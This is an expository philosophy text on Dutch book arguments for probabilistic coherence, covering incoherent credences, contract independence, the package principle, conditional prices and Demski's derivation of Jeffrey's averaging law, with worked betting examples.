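In 2013 Brian Hedden argued that Ramsey's Thesis gives the wrong prices for people whose beliefs break the laws of probability. He thinks such people should choose bets, like everything else, by expected utility, using their incoherent degrees of belief as the weights.

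Pettigrew illustrates the objection with Cináed, who believes that it will rain to degree 0.6 and that it won't to degree 0.2. Under Ramsey's Thesis, he must sell [rain, £100] for £65. He would then lose £35 if it rains and gain £65 if it doesn't, so by Hedden's rule the sale is worth

0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8.

Refusing is worth 0, so he should refuse. The price at which buying and selling are both worth 0 is £75. By the same calculation, [no rain, £100] is worth £25 to him. His prices add up to £100 even though his degrees of belief add up to 0.8, so the weather book from the start of this topic doesn't work against him.

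Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, give a general formula for these prices. If b is the agent's degree of belief, her price for a $1 contract on A is

b(A)/(b(A) + b(not-A)).

This equals b(A) when her beliefs in A and not-A add up to 1, but not in general. Someone who believes to degree 0.4 that it will rain and to degree 0.4 that it won't will price both contracts at 50 cents.

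She can still be open to a book when there are more than two possibilities. In one of Wroński and Godziszewski's examples, exactly one of three possibilities is true. The agent believes each of them to degree 1/3, but believes "one or the other" to degree only 1/2 for each pair. The formula gives a price of

(1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5

for each possibility. A bookmaker can sell her all three contracts for 40 cents each, so she pays $1.20 and gets back $1.

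The agent is safe from Dutch books if the prices from the formula obey the laws of probability, which can happen even when her beliefs are very strange. Halving all the beliefs of a coherent agent changes none of her prices, because the factors of one half cancel in the formula. Wroński and Godziszewski also describe an agent whose prices are coherent even though her degree of belief in a certainty is −3.

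The objection threatens the argument that starts from beliefs, because it breaks the link between beliefs and prices. It doesn't affect the books in Demski's game, which depend only on prices. By Demski's definition, Cináed's probability for rain is 0.75, whatever Cináed would say about his confidence. Wroński and Godziszewski see little to gain from identifying beliefs with prices, since they want to leave open what a degree of belief is. Whether beliefs are prices is a separate question from whether the prices are coherent.

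### Pettigrew's two replies

One reply is to let Cináed pay or accept any price that either Ramsey's Thesis or expected utility permits, and to count his beliefs as irrational if they permit a sure loss, even if they don't require one. A Dutch book argument then works again, but only with this stronger premise about what makes beliefs irrational.

Pettigrew supports this reply by showing that expected utility can yield contradictory recommendations for an incoherent agent. Suppose Cináed now believes in rain to degree 0.6 and in no rain to degree 0.4. He also believes to degree 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, and 0.3 in each kind of dry day. He must buy one of two £4 contracts, one paying £10 if it rains and the other paying £10 if it doesn't. If he considers only whether it rains, the first contract has an expected profit of £2 and the second has none. If he considers all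 four cases, these values are reversed. Pettigrew concludes that expected utility can at most permit a choice here, so other rules may permit different ones. Hedden thinks the example shows instead that the beliefs are irrational.

The permissive reply also has an awkward case. If someone believes a proposition and its negation each to degree 0.99, Ramsey's Thesis lets her pay £98 for a £100 contract on the proposition. She would be risking £98 to gain £2 on something she considers no more likely than its opposite. Expected utility lets her pay at most £50, which is much more sensible.

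Pettigrew's other reply accepts Hedden's rule and does without a book. One of Hedden's incoherent agents is safe from every Dutch book under that rule. There are three possible worlds. She believes that she is in the first to degree 0.7 and that she is in one of the other two to degree 0. Yet she believes that she is in one of the first two to degree 0.8, and in the third to degree 0. Pettigrew offers her these options:

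| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option A pays more than B in every world. But A pays the same in the second and third worlds, so she values it at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. B pays the same in the first two, so she values it at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 and chooses it. Her choice is bad for the same reason as accepting a sure loss, where refusing the bets would have been better in every case.

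Pettigrew proves that an option that is better in every world always has higher expected utility if and only if the agent's degrees of belief are a probability function multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. This condition includes every law of probability except the requirement to believe certainties to degree 1.

Pettigrew gets that last requirement by bringing back Ramsey's Thesis for one special case. Dima and Esther both believe to degree 0 that it won't rain. Dima believes to degree 0.01 that it will, and Esther to degree 0.99. According to expected utility theory, both should pay anything up to £100 for [rain, £100], because neither gives any weight to losing. Pettigrew thinks Dima can reasonably refuse to pay £99, so Ramsey's Thesis must be right for people who have no belief at all in the negation. It then applies to someone who believes a certainty to degree 0.9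 and its negation to degree 0. She will sell a £100 contract on the certainty for £90 and lose £10.

This is the weakest step in Pettigrew's argument. Multiplying all of a coherent agent's beliefs by 0.9 doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility, so on Hedden's rule the agent acts exactly as before. Wroński and Godziszewski think assigning 1 to certainties is only a convention. Pettigrew can answer that 1 stands for the strongest possible belief, so an agent who assigns less to something that must be true doubts it. But the case against such doubt rests on our intuitions about Dima.

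A defender of incoherent beliefs could also give up Hedden's rule. Alexander Pruss has proposed valuing options by a level set integral instead, which weights each additional unit of value by the agent's belief that she will get at least that much. This method avoids all Dutch books and some arguments like Pettigrew's. Suppose the agent with the three worlds is certain that she is in one of them. Option A then guarantees her 77 and adds one more unit in the first world, so it is worth 77 + 0.7 = 77.7. Option B guarantees 74 and adds a unit only in the third world, which she believes to degree 0, so it is worth 74. She now chooses A, even though her incoherent beliefs about the individual worlds have not changed.

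## Pricing several contracts together

Books with a single contract keep each price between zero and the full payoff, but they don't connect the prices of different contracts. Suppose an agent prices [win, $1] at 40 cents and [draw, $1] at 30 cents, where "win" and "draw" are results for the home team in a football match. The team can't both win and draw, so finite additivity requires her to price a $1 contract on "win or draw" at 70 cents.

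This requirement combines two claims. The first is that the pair of contracts is worth the same as the single contract on "win or draw", because they pay the same. A Dutch book supports this claim. The second is that the pair is worth the sum of the separate prices. This depends on contract independence, the assumption that a contract's price doesn't depend on the money or other contracts the agent holds.

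### Two contracts that pay the same as one

If the home team wins, the pair pays $1 from the win contract and nothing from the draw contract. If it draws, the pair again pays $1, and if it loses, the pair pays nothing. The contract on "win or draw" pays the same as the pair in each case.

Suppose the agent values the single contract at 70 cents and the pair at 60. The bookmaker starts her with the pair and charges her 5 cents to swap it for the single contract. She accepts, and whatever the result of the match, she has 5 cents less than if she had kept the pair. If she valued the pair more highly, he would charge her to swap in the other direction, so she is protected only if she values the two equally. This Dutch book takes one trade and works however she values the two contracts in the pair separately.

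### Adding the separate prices

If we assume contract independence, the price of the pair follows in three steps:

- The draw contract is worth 30 cents to her when she holds nothing, so it is also worth 30 cents when she holds the win contract. Holding both contracts is therefore as good as holding the win contract and 30 cents.
- The win contract is worth 40 cents to her whether or not she has 30 cents already. Holding it with 30 cents is therefore as good as having 70 cents.
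- By transitivity, holding both contracts is as good as having 70 cents.

Demski states contract independence only for comparisons of the form "the contract is no better than n", but it also covers these indifferences. Suppose the draw contract were worth less than 30 cents to her once she held the win contract. By the condition on small charges, she would then also prefer some sum slightly below 30 cents to the draw contract. By contract independence, the draw contract would be no better than that sum to her when she held nothing, which contradicts her price of 30 cents.

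Demski's *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* presents this part of the proof as another Dutch book. Suppose the agent values the pair at only 60 cents. She starts with both contracts, and the bookmaker buys them for 65 cents. He then sells her the win contract for 39 cents and the draw contract for 29. She has both contracts again and is 3 cents poorer.

The last sale works only if holding the win contract doesn't lower her price for the draw contract. Without contract independence, she can reason that the win contract she already holds is worth 40 cents and the pair is worth 60, so she should pay at most 20 cents for the draw contract. If the bookmaker lowers his price to 20 cents, he takes in 59 cents for contracts that cost him 65. With contract independence, the three steps above show that she can value the pair at 60 cents only if her preferences are intransitive. The Dutch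 book is then a money pump, so there is no need for a separate Dutch book to establish additivity.

We could hope that some cleverer book would establish contract independence, but none can. Imagine an agent who thinks rain is as likely as not, and for whom each extra dollar is worth half as much as the one before. Her utility for m dollars is −2^(−m), and she maximizes expected utility. Her price c for [rain, $1] satisfies

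2^(−c) = ½ × 2^(−1) + ½ × 1 = ¾,

so c is about 41.5 cents. She prices [no rain, $1] at 41.5 cents as well, but the two contracts together are certain to pay $1 and are worth exactly $1 to her. If she already holds the rain contract, she will pay up to 58.5 cents for the other.

This agent meets Demski's other seven conditions, so only contract independence excludes her. Giving her an extra dollar in every case halves all her utilities, which doesn't change her rankings, so her prices don't depend on her wealth, unlike those of the agent with logarithmic utility. Like that agent, she refuses any trade that lowers her expected utility, so she is safe from every generalized Dutch book.

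Pruss (2019) describes two ways of valuing a wager. The direct way is to multiply each payoff by the agent's degree of belief in the event that triggers it, and add the results. The indirect way is to work out the total payoff in every possible case and then take an expectation. The two agree if her degrees of belief are additive. But suppose she believes in rain and in no rain to degree 0.4 each, and is certain that one or the other is true. Then a $1 contract on rain and a $1 contract on no rain are together worth 80 cents by the direct way and $1 by the indirect way. Pruss points out that the usual Dutch book theorem relies on the direct way.

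### Schick's objection

Frederic Schick pressed this objection in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), and Henry Kyburg had raised it in 1978. As Armendt sets it out, an agent might price the win contract at 40 cents, the draw contract at 30, and both the pair and the contract on "win or draw" at 60, which violates additivity. She puts one price on each set of payments, however a bookmaker describes it. She also values a collection of bets as a whole, so she turns down any collection that would guarantee a loss, and no one can make a Dutch book against her.

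Sometimes such prices are obviously sensible. In Armendt's example, someone has $2, the bus costs $1, and a cab, which he would prefer, costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a fair die lands on six. He would make the same bet on a five instead, but not both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

We can check this by giving walking a value of 0, the bus 0.5 and the cab 1. With one bet, he has one chance in six of a cab and otherwise takes the bus, so his expected value is about 0.58, which is better than the 0.5 he gets without betting. With both bets, he has one chance in three of a cab and otherwise walks, so his expected value is only about 0.33.

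Armendt considers it a distraction to state the objection as one about time, in which making the first bet changes what the second is worth. The probability axioms apply to beliefs held at a single moment, so a critic needs a case where, at one moment, the prices of the separate bets don't add up to the price of the pair. The traveller has such prices before he bets on anything.

### Armendt's replies

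Armendt's diagnosis of a Dutch book, that the agent has valued one option in two ways, supports only half of additivity. Someone who prices a win contract and a draw contract as a pair differently from a single contract on "win or draw" has put two prices on the same payments. But each contract on its own is a different option from the pair. Armendt accepts that an agent whose separate prices don't add up to the price of the pair isn't inconsistent in this way.

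He proposes closing the gap by stating payoffs in units of value instead of dollars. The traveller's trouble then disappears, because his two bets have equal stakes in dollars but different stakes in value. The first risks nothing of value, since he has a dollar to spare, but adding the second puts his bus ride at risk.

If the traveller maximizes expected utility and we pay him in utility, additivity follows by calculation. A critic can then ask why he should maximize expected utility. The usual answer is a representation theorem. Armendt concedes that each of these theorems relies on an axiom the critic is likely to question. Jeffrey wrote of his own impartiality axiom, "The axiom is there because we need it". Savage's theorem relies on the sure-thing principle, which says that an agent choosing between two acts should ignore the cases in which they have the same consequence.

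Armendt also has a reply that doesn't need a full theory of utility. Suppose someone rejects the pair, even with payoffs in value, because a double loss bothers him more than twice as much as a single one. He should then also object to doubling the stake on a single bet. But Dutch book arguments already assume that an agent's betting odds stay the same when the stakes change. Armendt defends this assumption by saying that what we believe doesn't depend on how much we stand to lose. On Armendt's view, the critic has rejected this earlier assumption rather than found a new problem with the argument.

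The agent who values each extra dollar half as much as the last is an example. She pays 41.5 cents for [rain, $1] but 67.8 cents for [rain, $2], which is less than twice as much, so her odds change with the stakes.

Armendt admits that the reply covers only pairs of contracts worth less than the sum of their parts. Some people, perhaps mistakenly, would pay more for a broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that together provide the same coverage. No earlier assumption rules this out. He answers that such cases would have to be common to undermine a Dutch book argument, which he regards as an illustration rather than a proof. That may be enough for his purposes, but a proof that coherent prices must be additive can't ignore exceptions because they are rare.

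### Packages of bets

The package principle is Hájek's name for the assumption that a collection of bets is worth the sum of its parts. Patrick Maher also rejected it in *Betting on Theories* (1993). In a debate about Dutch books whose bets are spread over time, Maher distinguished accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act, which is an act that another available act does better than in every case. He thought only choosing a dominated act was irrational.

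In the football match, this distinction makes it hard to defend additivity with a Dutch book. If the bookmaker offers all his trades at once, refusing them dominates accepting them, so an agent with Schick's preferences refuses. If he offers them one at a time, she may never face a choice in which one option beats another in every case. If she then ends up with a sure loss, Maher would not call any of her choices irrational. The loss still counts against her under Demski's regret standard, which compares the end of the game with the start.

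Hájek describes two ways bets can interfere with each other. Their prizes may interact. For example, two prizes together might buy a bus ticket when neither would alone. This can't happen with the contracts on a win and a draw, because they never both pay. The costs of two bets can still add up, though, as they did for the traveller. Placing one bet may also affect the outcome of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood.

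We might restrict Dutch books to bets that don't interfere with one another. Hájek replies that this would make the Dutch book theorem false, because someone might violate the probability axioms only where bets do interfere, and then no permitted Dutch book could be made against them. A defender therefore has to justify the package principle without giving up the rest of the argument.

Demski's imaginary contracts avoid both kinds of interference without restricting the propositions, because nobody can buy a bus ticket with imaginary money and a wife can't object to a bet her husband never places. Contract independence is therefore a natural stipulation, but not a required one. The agent whose dollars halve in value can treat imaginary dollars the same way, and we can exclude her only by stipulating that imaginary money doesn't work that way.

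Someone who accepts the package principle for a few bets may still reject it for infinitely many. Hájek recounts a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can safely eat any finite number of them, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Each further piece makes her slightly better off, whatever else she eats, but eating them all leaves her much worse off. Demski's argument uses only finite packages, and it doesn't establish countable additivity, the version of the axiom for infinite lists of exclusive propositions.

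### Combining only bets that rise and fall together

We could limit the package principle to bets that can't offset each other, rather than defend it in general. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) worked out the consequences of this restriction in *Dutch books*. They left out the bookmaker and the order of the trades, and described a gamble by its payoff in each state, in units that the agent values equally. They defined a book as a list of preferences for one gamble over another in which the preferred gambles together pay less than the rejected ones in every state.

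Diecidue and Wakker considered an agent with complete and transitive preferences and an exact price for every gamble. She cannot be Dutch-booked if and only if she meets two conditions: she prefers gambles that pay more in every state, and adding the same gamble to both sides of a comparison never changes her preference. She meets both conditions if and only if she maximizes expected value under some assignment of probabilities to the states. De Finetti emphasized the first condition, but Diecidue and Wakker think the second is the central one. It plays the same part in their theorem as contract independence does in Demski's.

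Some violations look like mistakes. A roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and a $1 bet on the winning number makes a profit of $35. A gambler may prefer each of these bets to not betting. But if he makes all 37, he wins $35 on one and loses $36 on the others, so he loses $1 whichever number comes up.

Other violations look more reasonable. Suppose someone prefers $9 to a gamble that pays $20 on heads, and also prefers $9 to one that pays $20 on tails. The two preferred options total $18, but the two gambles together pay $20 for certain. Or suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls and another contains an unknown mixture. Many people would rather win $1 on a black ball from the known urn than slightly more than $1 on a black ball from the unknown one, and likewise for red. Yet the two bets on the known urn together pay $1 for certain, which is slightly less than the two bets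 on the unknown urn pay.

In all these cases, the good outcome of one gamble makes up for the bad outcome of another. Diecidue and Wakker therefore count a book as objectionable only if its gambles are comonotonic, meaning that no two of them rank any pair of states in opposite ways. Agents who are free of comonotonic books maximize Choquet expected value, which is calculated using a capacity, a function that gives each event a weight from 0 to 1. Impossible events have a weight of 0, certain events have a weight of 1, and an event never has less weight than any event it contains. The weights of mutually exclusive events don't have to add up to the weight of their union.

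Choquet expected value works like Pruss's level set integral, with the capacity in place of the agent's degrees of belief. The weight of a payoff is the capacity of getting at least that much, minus the capacity of getting more. Suppose rain and no rain each have a capacity of 0.4. In [rain, $1], the $1 payoff has a weight of 0.4 and the $0 payoff has a weight of 0.6, so the contract is worth 40 cents. The contract [no rain, $1] is also worth 40 cents, but the two together are worth $1 because they pay $1 whether or not it rains.

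The agent in the first weather example had these same prices and lost 20 cents by selling both contracts. The Choquet agent wouldn't sell at those prices. If she sells the rain contract, she owes $1 if it rains, so dry weather is the better outcome for her. It has a weight of 0.4, which leaves a weight of 0.6 for the debt. She therefore asks at least 60 cents for the contract, although she would pay only 40 cents to buy it.

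Her preferences also weaken Armendt's argument about stakes. She values [rain, $2] at exactly 80 cents, so her odds don't depend on the stakes, yet her prices aren't additive. The same is true of a roulette player whose capacity for each number is slightly more than 1/36. He likes each bet at any stake but dislikes all 37 together. So even an agent who values a pair of contracts at less than the sum of their separate values needn't be sensitive to stakes.

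Two contracts on mutually exclusive propositions are never comonotonic if each could pay, because each pays only when the other doesn't. The restriction to comonotonic contracts therefore excludes the combinations that finite additivity is about. Diecidue and Wakker think theories of this kind are mainly useful for describing behaviour, and they don't claim that people ought to choose this way.

Demski's game can also be harder on such an agent than their definition of a book. Take another urn, made famous by Daniel Ellsberg, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a contract on red to one on black, but prefer a contract on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Suppose the agent would pay a cent for each of these preferences. The bookmaker considers how she would rank red and black if she knew the ball wasn't yellow:

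- If she would like red at least as much as black, he starts her with "red or yellow", charges her a cent to swap it for "black or yellow", and tests for yellow. If the ball is yellow, both contracts pay and she is a cent down. If it isn't, she has paid a cent for a contract she likes no better than the one she gave up.
- If she would prefer black, he starts her with black, charges her a cent to swap it for red, and again tests for yellow. If the ball is yellow, neither contract pays. Otherwise she has paid a cent to replace the contract she now prefers.

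She regrets the game either way, and the argument doesn't use contract independence. She could object that her ranking of red and black, once she knows the ball isn't yellow, may depend on what she would have won on yellow. But Demski's prospects don't include that information, so she can't make this objection within his game. The agent whose dollars halve in value also avoids this Dutch book, because she maximizes expected utility.

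### The price of a larger contract

Given contract independence, the price of a contract is proportional to what it pays. Two copies of [A, m] pay the same as one copy of [A, 2m], so an agent must value them equally to avoid a Dutch book. The second copy is worth as much as the first, so [A, 2m] costs twice as much as [A, m]. The same argument covers any whole number of copies. It also covers fractions, since three copies of [A, $1] pay the same as one copy of [A, $3], so each is worth a third as much. [A, m] and [A, −m] cancel out, so the price of [A, −m] is minus the price of [A, m].

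If money comes in real numbers, we can reach the remaining amounts by squeezing. A contract that pays more can't cost less, so the price of [A, √2] lies between the prices for fractions just below √2 and just above it. For every m, then,

price of [A, m] = m × price of [A, $1].

Demski calls this lemma "Exchange Rate" because it makes the probability of A the rate at which the agent exchanges money that depends on A for guaranteed money.

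His proof is shorter because he takes 1/m copies of [A, m]. This assumes that n copies are worth n times as much as one copy for every n in his number system, which contract independence doesn't guarantee when n is infinitesimal. Suppose an agent prices [rain, $1] and [no rain, $1] at 50 cents each, but prices [rain, ε] at ε/3 and [no rain, ε] at 2ε/3. She values any larger payment by pricing its finite and infinitesimal parts separately. Her prices are additive and don't depend on what else she holds. Nobody can exploit the mismatch between her dollar and infinitesimal prices, because no finite number of infinitesimal gains makes up for a finite loss.

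We can repair the lemma by also requiring proportional pricing of contracts. The construction that priced every contract at zero meets this requirement, so the requirement still doesn't restrict the agent's original preferences.

### Contracts that are called off

De Finetti also used bets that are cancelled in some circumstances. A contract on A called off unless B pays $1 if A and B are both true, and nothing if B is true but A is false. If B is false, the seller returns the price. Let B be "it rains" and A be "the home team wins". Suppose the agent prices [rain, $1] at 50 cents and ["rain and a home win", $1] at 20 cents, and that she will pay 50 cents for a contract on a home win called off unless it rains. The bookmaker makes three trades with her:

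| | Rain, home win | Rain, no home win | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the called-off contract for 50¢ | +50¢ | −50¢ | 0 |
| She sells ["rain and a home win", $1] for 20¢ | −80¢ | +20¢ | +20¢ |
| She buys [rain, 50¢] for 25¢ | +25¢ | +25¢ | −25¢ |
| Net result | −5¢ | −5¢ | −5¢ |

The scaling rule gives the price of the last contract. If she priced the called-off contract at 30 cents instead, the bookmaker would reverse the trades and use [rain, 30¢]. She would again lose 5 cents.

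To find the right price q, we can build the called-off contract out of ordinary ones. Getting q back if it doesn't rain is the same as holding [no rain, q], so the called-off contract pays exactly what ["rain and a home win", $1] and [no rain, q] pay together. The price of the pair, in dollars, is 0.2 + 0.5q. This equals q only when q is 0.4. In general, with Pr for the price of a $1 contract,

q = Pr(A and B)/Pr(B).

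This ratio is the standard definition of the conditional probability of A given B. It is defined only when Pr(B) is positive, which Demski's game guarantees for every proposition that could be true. Since the derivation adds the prices of two contracts, anyone who rejects contract independence can reject the ratio too.

Demski's prospects contain another conditional price, the amount the agent would pay for [home win, $1] if she took "it rains" as true. Suppose this is 50 cents. The bookmaker starts her with ["rain and a home win", $1], which she values at 20 cents. He offers her [rain, 45¢], worth 22.5 cents to her, in exchange for that contract and a fee of 2 cents. She accepts, and he tests for rain. If it stays dry, she has lost the fee. If it rains, she has 43 cents instead of a contract she now values at 50. She regrets the trade in both cases, and a similar book works if her price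 is below 40 cents. So this price must also equal the ratio. It is part of her present ranking of prospects, and the game does not determine what she will pay after she actually sees rain.

With real contracts, the called-off price can be a poor guide to conditional belief. Hájek adapts an example from Colin Howson in which a bet pays $1 if you come to know that the CIA is spying on you, and is called off if it isn't spying on you. You may think that if the CIA is spying on you, you will probably never find out, because it is good at hiding. But settling the bet requires establishing whether it is spying on you, and if it is, you will then know. You should therefore pay nearly $1 for the bet, even though your conditional degree of belief is low. Imaginary contracts avoid this problem only if we stipulate that the agent learns nothing when they are settled.

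## Linking contract prices to the value of outcomes

Contracts pay only money, while the agent's original preferences concern things like walks and the weather. To connect them, we price propositions too. Let V(A) be the sum of money worth as much to her as A's being true, so that she is indifferent between (A, 0, ∅) and (⊤, V(A), ∅). Since ⊤ is true anyway, V(⊤) = 0. If V(A) is negative, she would pay to avoid A.

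Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or wet, and the agent has these prices:

| | Price of a $1 contract (probability) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/4 | $2 |
| Cloudy | 1/4 | $0 |
| Wet | 1/2 | −$1 |

She finds a wet day plus a dollar exactly as good as leaving the weather undecided. A dry day is either sunny or cloudy. The table doesn't give the value of a dry day, and we want to know whether she can choose it freely.

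### A proposition ranks between its parts

A dry day is either sunny or cloudy, so it shouldn't be better than a sunny day or worse than a cloudy one. Jeffrey's theory includes this as an axiom called averaging. If A and B can't both be true and A ⪯ B, then A ⪯ "A or B" ⪯ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes averaging as the requirement that no proposition be strictly better or worse than all the ways it could come true.

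Demski derives averaging from two Dutch books that use no contracts. Suppose the agent values a dry day at $3. The bookmaker starts her with a sunny day and charges her 50 cents to swap it for a dry one. He then tests whether it is sunny. She ends up with either a sunny day or a cloudy day, and is 50 cents poorer. Without the swap, she would have had a sunny day without paying, which she prefers to both outcomes.

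Now suppose she values a dry day at −$1, less than a cloudy one. He starts her with a dry day and charges her 50 cents to swap it for a cloudy one. She could have had a sunny or cloudy day for free, and either would have been better than paying 50 cents for a cloudy one.

She can't value a dry day at exactly $2 either. The bookmaker could then move her from a sunny day to a dry one for nothing, and she would regret it if the day turned out cloudy. This Dutch book relies on his right to choose for her when she is indifferent, as did the one against zero prices.

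Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, states averaging in this strict form and notes that it rules out probabilities of zero. If a cloudy day had zero probability, a dry day would be exactly as good as a sunny one. Averaging therefore imposes the same requirement as regularity, but without mentioning contracts.

Averaging still allows any value between $0 and $2 for a dry day. But the agent thinks sunny and cloudy days equally likely, so the value should be halfway between them. The general law, for any A and B that can't both be true, is

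V(A∨B)Pr(A∨B) = V(A)Pr(A) + V(B)Pr(B).

For a dry day, this gives V × 1/2 = 2 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/4, so V = $1. Dividing both sides of the law by Pr(A∨B) gives Jeffrey's weighted average for the value of a proposition.

### Demski's book for the law

If the agent values a dry day at 50 cents, it satisfies averaging but breaks the law. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski tries to make a Dutch book against such an agent using contracts with negative payoffs, which are debts.

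The debt [sunny, −$2] cancels the value of a sunny day, and its price is −50 cents. The debt [dry, −50¢] cancels the value she gives to a dry day, and its price is −25 cents. She therefore prefers the smaller debt and will pay up to 25 cents to swap. (A cloudy day is worth nothing to her, so there is nothing to cancel. Demski also adjusts each amount slightly to leave a margin.) The bookmaker starts her with the debt on a sunny day and charges her 20 cents for the swap:

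| | Sunny | Cloudy | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she keeps the first debt | −$2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| If she swaps | −$0.70 | −$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| Difference | +$1.30 | −$0.70 | −$0.20 |

She gains $1.30 if it is sunny, so she doesn't regret every outcome and this isn't a Dutch book. Testing only whether the day is dry doesn't help, because on a day she knows only to be dry, the probability of sunshine is 1/2. The $2 debt therefore costs her $1 on average, while she loses only 70 cents if she has swapped.

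Choosing other amounts wouldn't fix this. The weather is undecided both before and after the swap, so Demski compares the agent's results with what she would have had in the same weather. The value she places on the weather then cancels out, leaving only the money, and there is nothing wrong with her contract prices. To exploit how she values a dry day, the bookmaker has to get her to trade one proposition for another.

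### A book that works

Consider the contracts [dry, −50¢] and [wet, $1]. Their prices are −25 cents and 50 cents, so together they are worth 25 cents to the agent. Yet they offset the weather exactly:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| What the contracts pay | −50¢ | +100¢ |
| What she thinks the weather is worth | +50¢ | −100¢ |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The bookmaker starts her with a wet day and a dollar, (wet, $1, ∅), which is worth 0 to her. He offers to swap it for undecided weather and the two contracts, for a fee of 20 cents. She values the new prospect at 25 − 20 = 5 cents, so she accepts. He then tests whether the day is wet.

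If it is wet, she has 80 cents instead of the dollar she started with. If it is dry, she has a dry day but has lost 70 cents, a combination she values at −20 cents. Her starting prospect could only have remained a wet day with a dollar, which is worth 0 to her, so she strictly regrets both outcomes.

The bookmaker starts her with a wet day and a dollar because no test can change that prospect and she considers it exactly as good as nothing. If he had started her with undecided weather and no money, she would have been 80 cents better off on a wet day.

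In the earlier books about contracts, the loss was in money. Here, if the day turns out dry, she has $1.70 less than she started with, but she also has a dry day instead of a wet one. She counts this as a loss only because she values a dry day at 50 cents. If she valued it at $1, the trade would leave her 30 cents better off by her own valuation. The book shows that her prices are inconsistent, but not which one she should change. She could keep valuing a dry day at 50 cents and change her probabilities instead.

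### The general proof

The same method works for any partition, a list of propositions of which exactly one must be true. Let P₁ to Pₙ be a partition in which every proposition could be true. The bookmaker uses the contracts [P₁, −V(P₁)] to [Pₙ, −V(Pₙ)]. Whichever proposition turns out true, its contract cancels its value, so every result is worth 0 to the agent. The contracts together should therefore be worth 0 as well, which means that

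V(P₁)Pr(P₁) + … + V(Pₙ)Pr(Pₙ) = 0.

If she values the contracts at more than 0, he starts her with P₁ and the payment −V(P₁), which together are worth 0 to her. He then offers to swap this prospect for ⊤ and the contracts, for a fee of half what she thinks the contracts are worth. She accepts, and he tests every proposition in the partition. Each result is worth 0 minus the fee, whereas the starting prospect would still have been worth 0.

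If she values the contracts at less than 0, he reverses the trade. Suppose she thinks they are worth −10 cents. He starts her with ⊤ and the contracts, and charges 5 cents to swap them for P₁ and the payment −V(P₁). She accepts because −5 cents is better than −10. But if she had kept the contracts, every possible result would have been worth 0.

The law follows by comparing two partitions. Let C be the proposition that neither A nor B is true. One partition consists of A, B and C, and the other of "A or B" and C. This gives

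V(A)Pr(A) + V(B)Pr(B) + V(C)Pr(C) = 0

V(A∨B)Pr(A∨B) + V(C)Pr(C) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the law. If A and B cover every possibility, C is ⊥ and drops out. The law then follows from the remaining equation because V(⊤) = 0.

In the weather example, the values of the three kinds of day, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 2 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/2 = 0, as they should. The weighted values of "dry" and "wet" add up to 0.5 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = −0.25. The contracts reverse the signs, which is why she thought they were worth 25 cents.

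This proof assumes that every proposition and every contract has an exact price. Measuring money in real numbers guarantees this. The condition on large charges implies that some sums are better than A and others are worse. The condition on small charges implies that there is no smallest better sum and no largest worse sum. The real numbers have no gaps, so the sum at the boundary is exactly as good as A.

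Under Demski's three-step rule, no sum of money is close to the difference in value between a preferred proposition and a worse one, so a bookmaker can't write a contract that cancels that difference. Demski's own proof has the same problem, because it uses sums very close to the values of A, B and "A or B".

We can fix this by requiring exact prices. The one-dollar rule meets this requirement, because an agent who prefers A to B finds A exactly as good as B plus a dollar. Requiring exact prices therefore doesn't rule out any original preferences in advance. From here on, a coherent extension must have exact prices and price contracts in proportion to what they pay.

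### Applying the law to actions

The familiar rule of expected utility concerns actions. Schwarz's chapter *Risk* derives it from the law. Suppose a walk is worth $5 to the agent on a dry day and −$1 on a wet one. "I go for a walk" is true if she has a dry walk or a wet walk, so the law gives its value as

5 × Pr(dry given walk) − 1 × Pr(wet given walk).

If walking gives her no information about the weather, both probabilities are 1/2 and the walk is worth $2. This is the usual expected utility, with the weather as the state and the kind of walk as the outcome.

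But suppose she usually walks only after hearing a good forecast, so that the probability of a dry day given that she walks is 0.9. Under the law, the walk is then worth $4.40. Much of this value comes from the walk being evidence of dry weather, which it does not cause.

Broome discusses a case in which this matters more. You and your twin must each choose between acting nice and acting nasty, and you care only about your own payoff. If you both act nice, you get 5, and if you both act nasty, you get 1. If only you act nasty, you get 7, and if only your twin does, you get 0. The two of you think so much alike that you will probably make the same choice.

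If there is a 90% chance that your twin acts the same way as you, "I act nice" is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But you get more by acting nasty whatever your twin does, and your choice has no effect on hers, so most people think you should act nasty.

Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory is still sound as a theory of valuation, even if it fails as a theory of decision. You should be pleased to learn that you are going to act nice, because this would be evidence that your twin will too.

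Demski calls his result the nicest justification he knows of for evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. The result supports the evidential way of valuing propositions. If you preferred "I act nasty" to "I act nice" as propositions, but kept the same probabilities and the same values for the four combinations, a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against you. But Demski's game only concerns which propositions you would rather have true, so a critic of evidential decision theory can accept the law for those preferences and still act nasty.

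### Showing that no book exists

We have shown that a coherent extension must obey the law. Demski also proves a converse theorem. Suppose the agent's original choices always go to the proposition with the highest V, for some V and Pr that obey the law. Suppose also that Pr obeys the probability axioms and is positive for every proposition that could be true. Then her preferences have a coherent extension, meaning one that is safe from every Dutch book.

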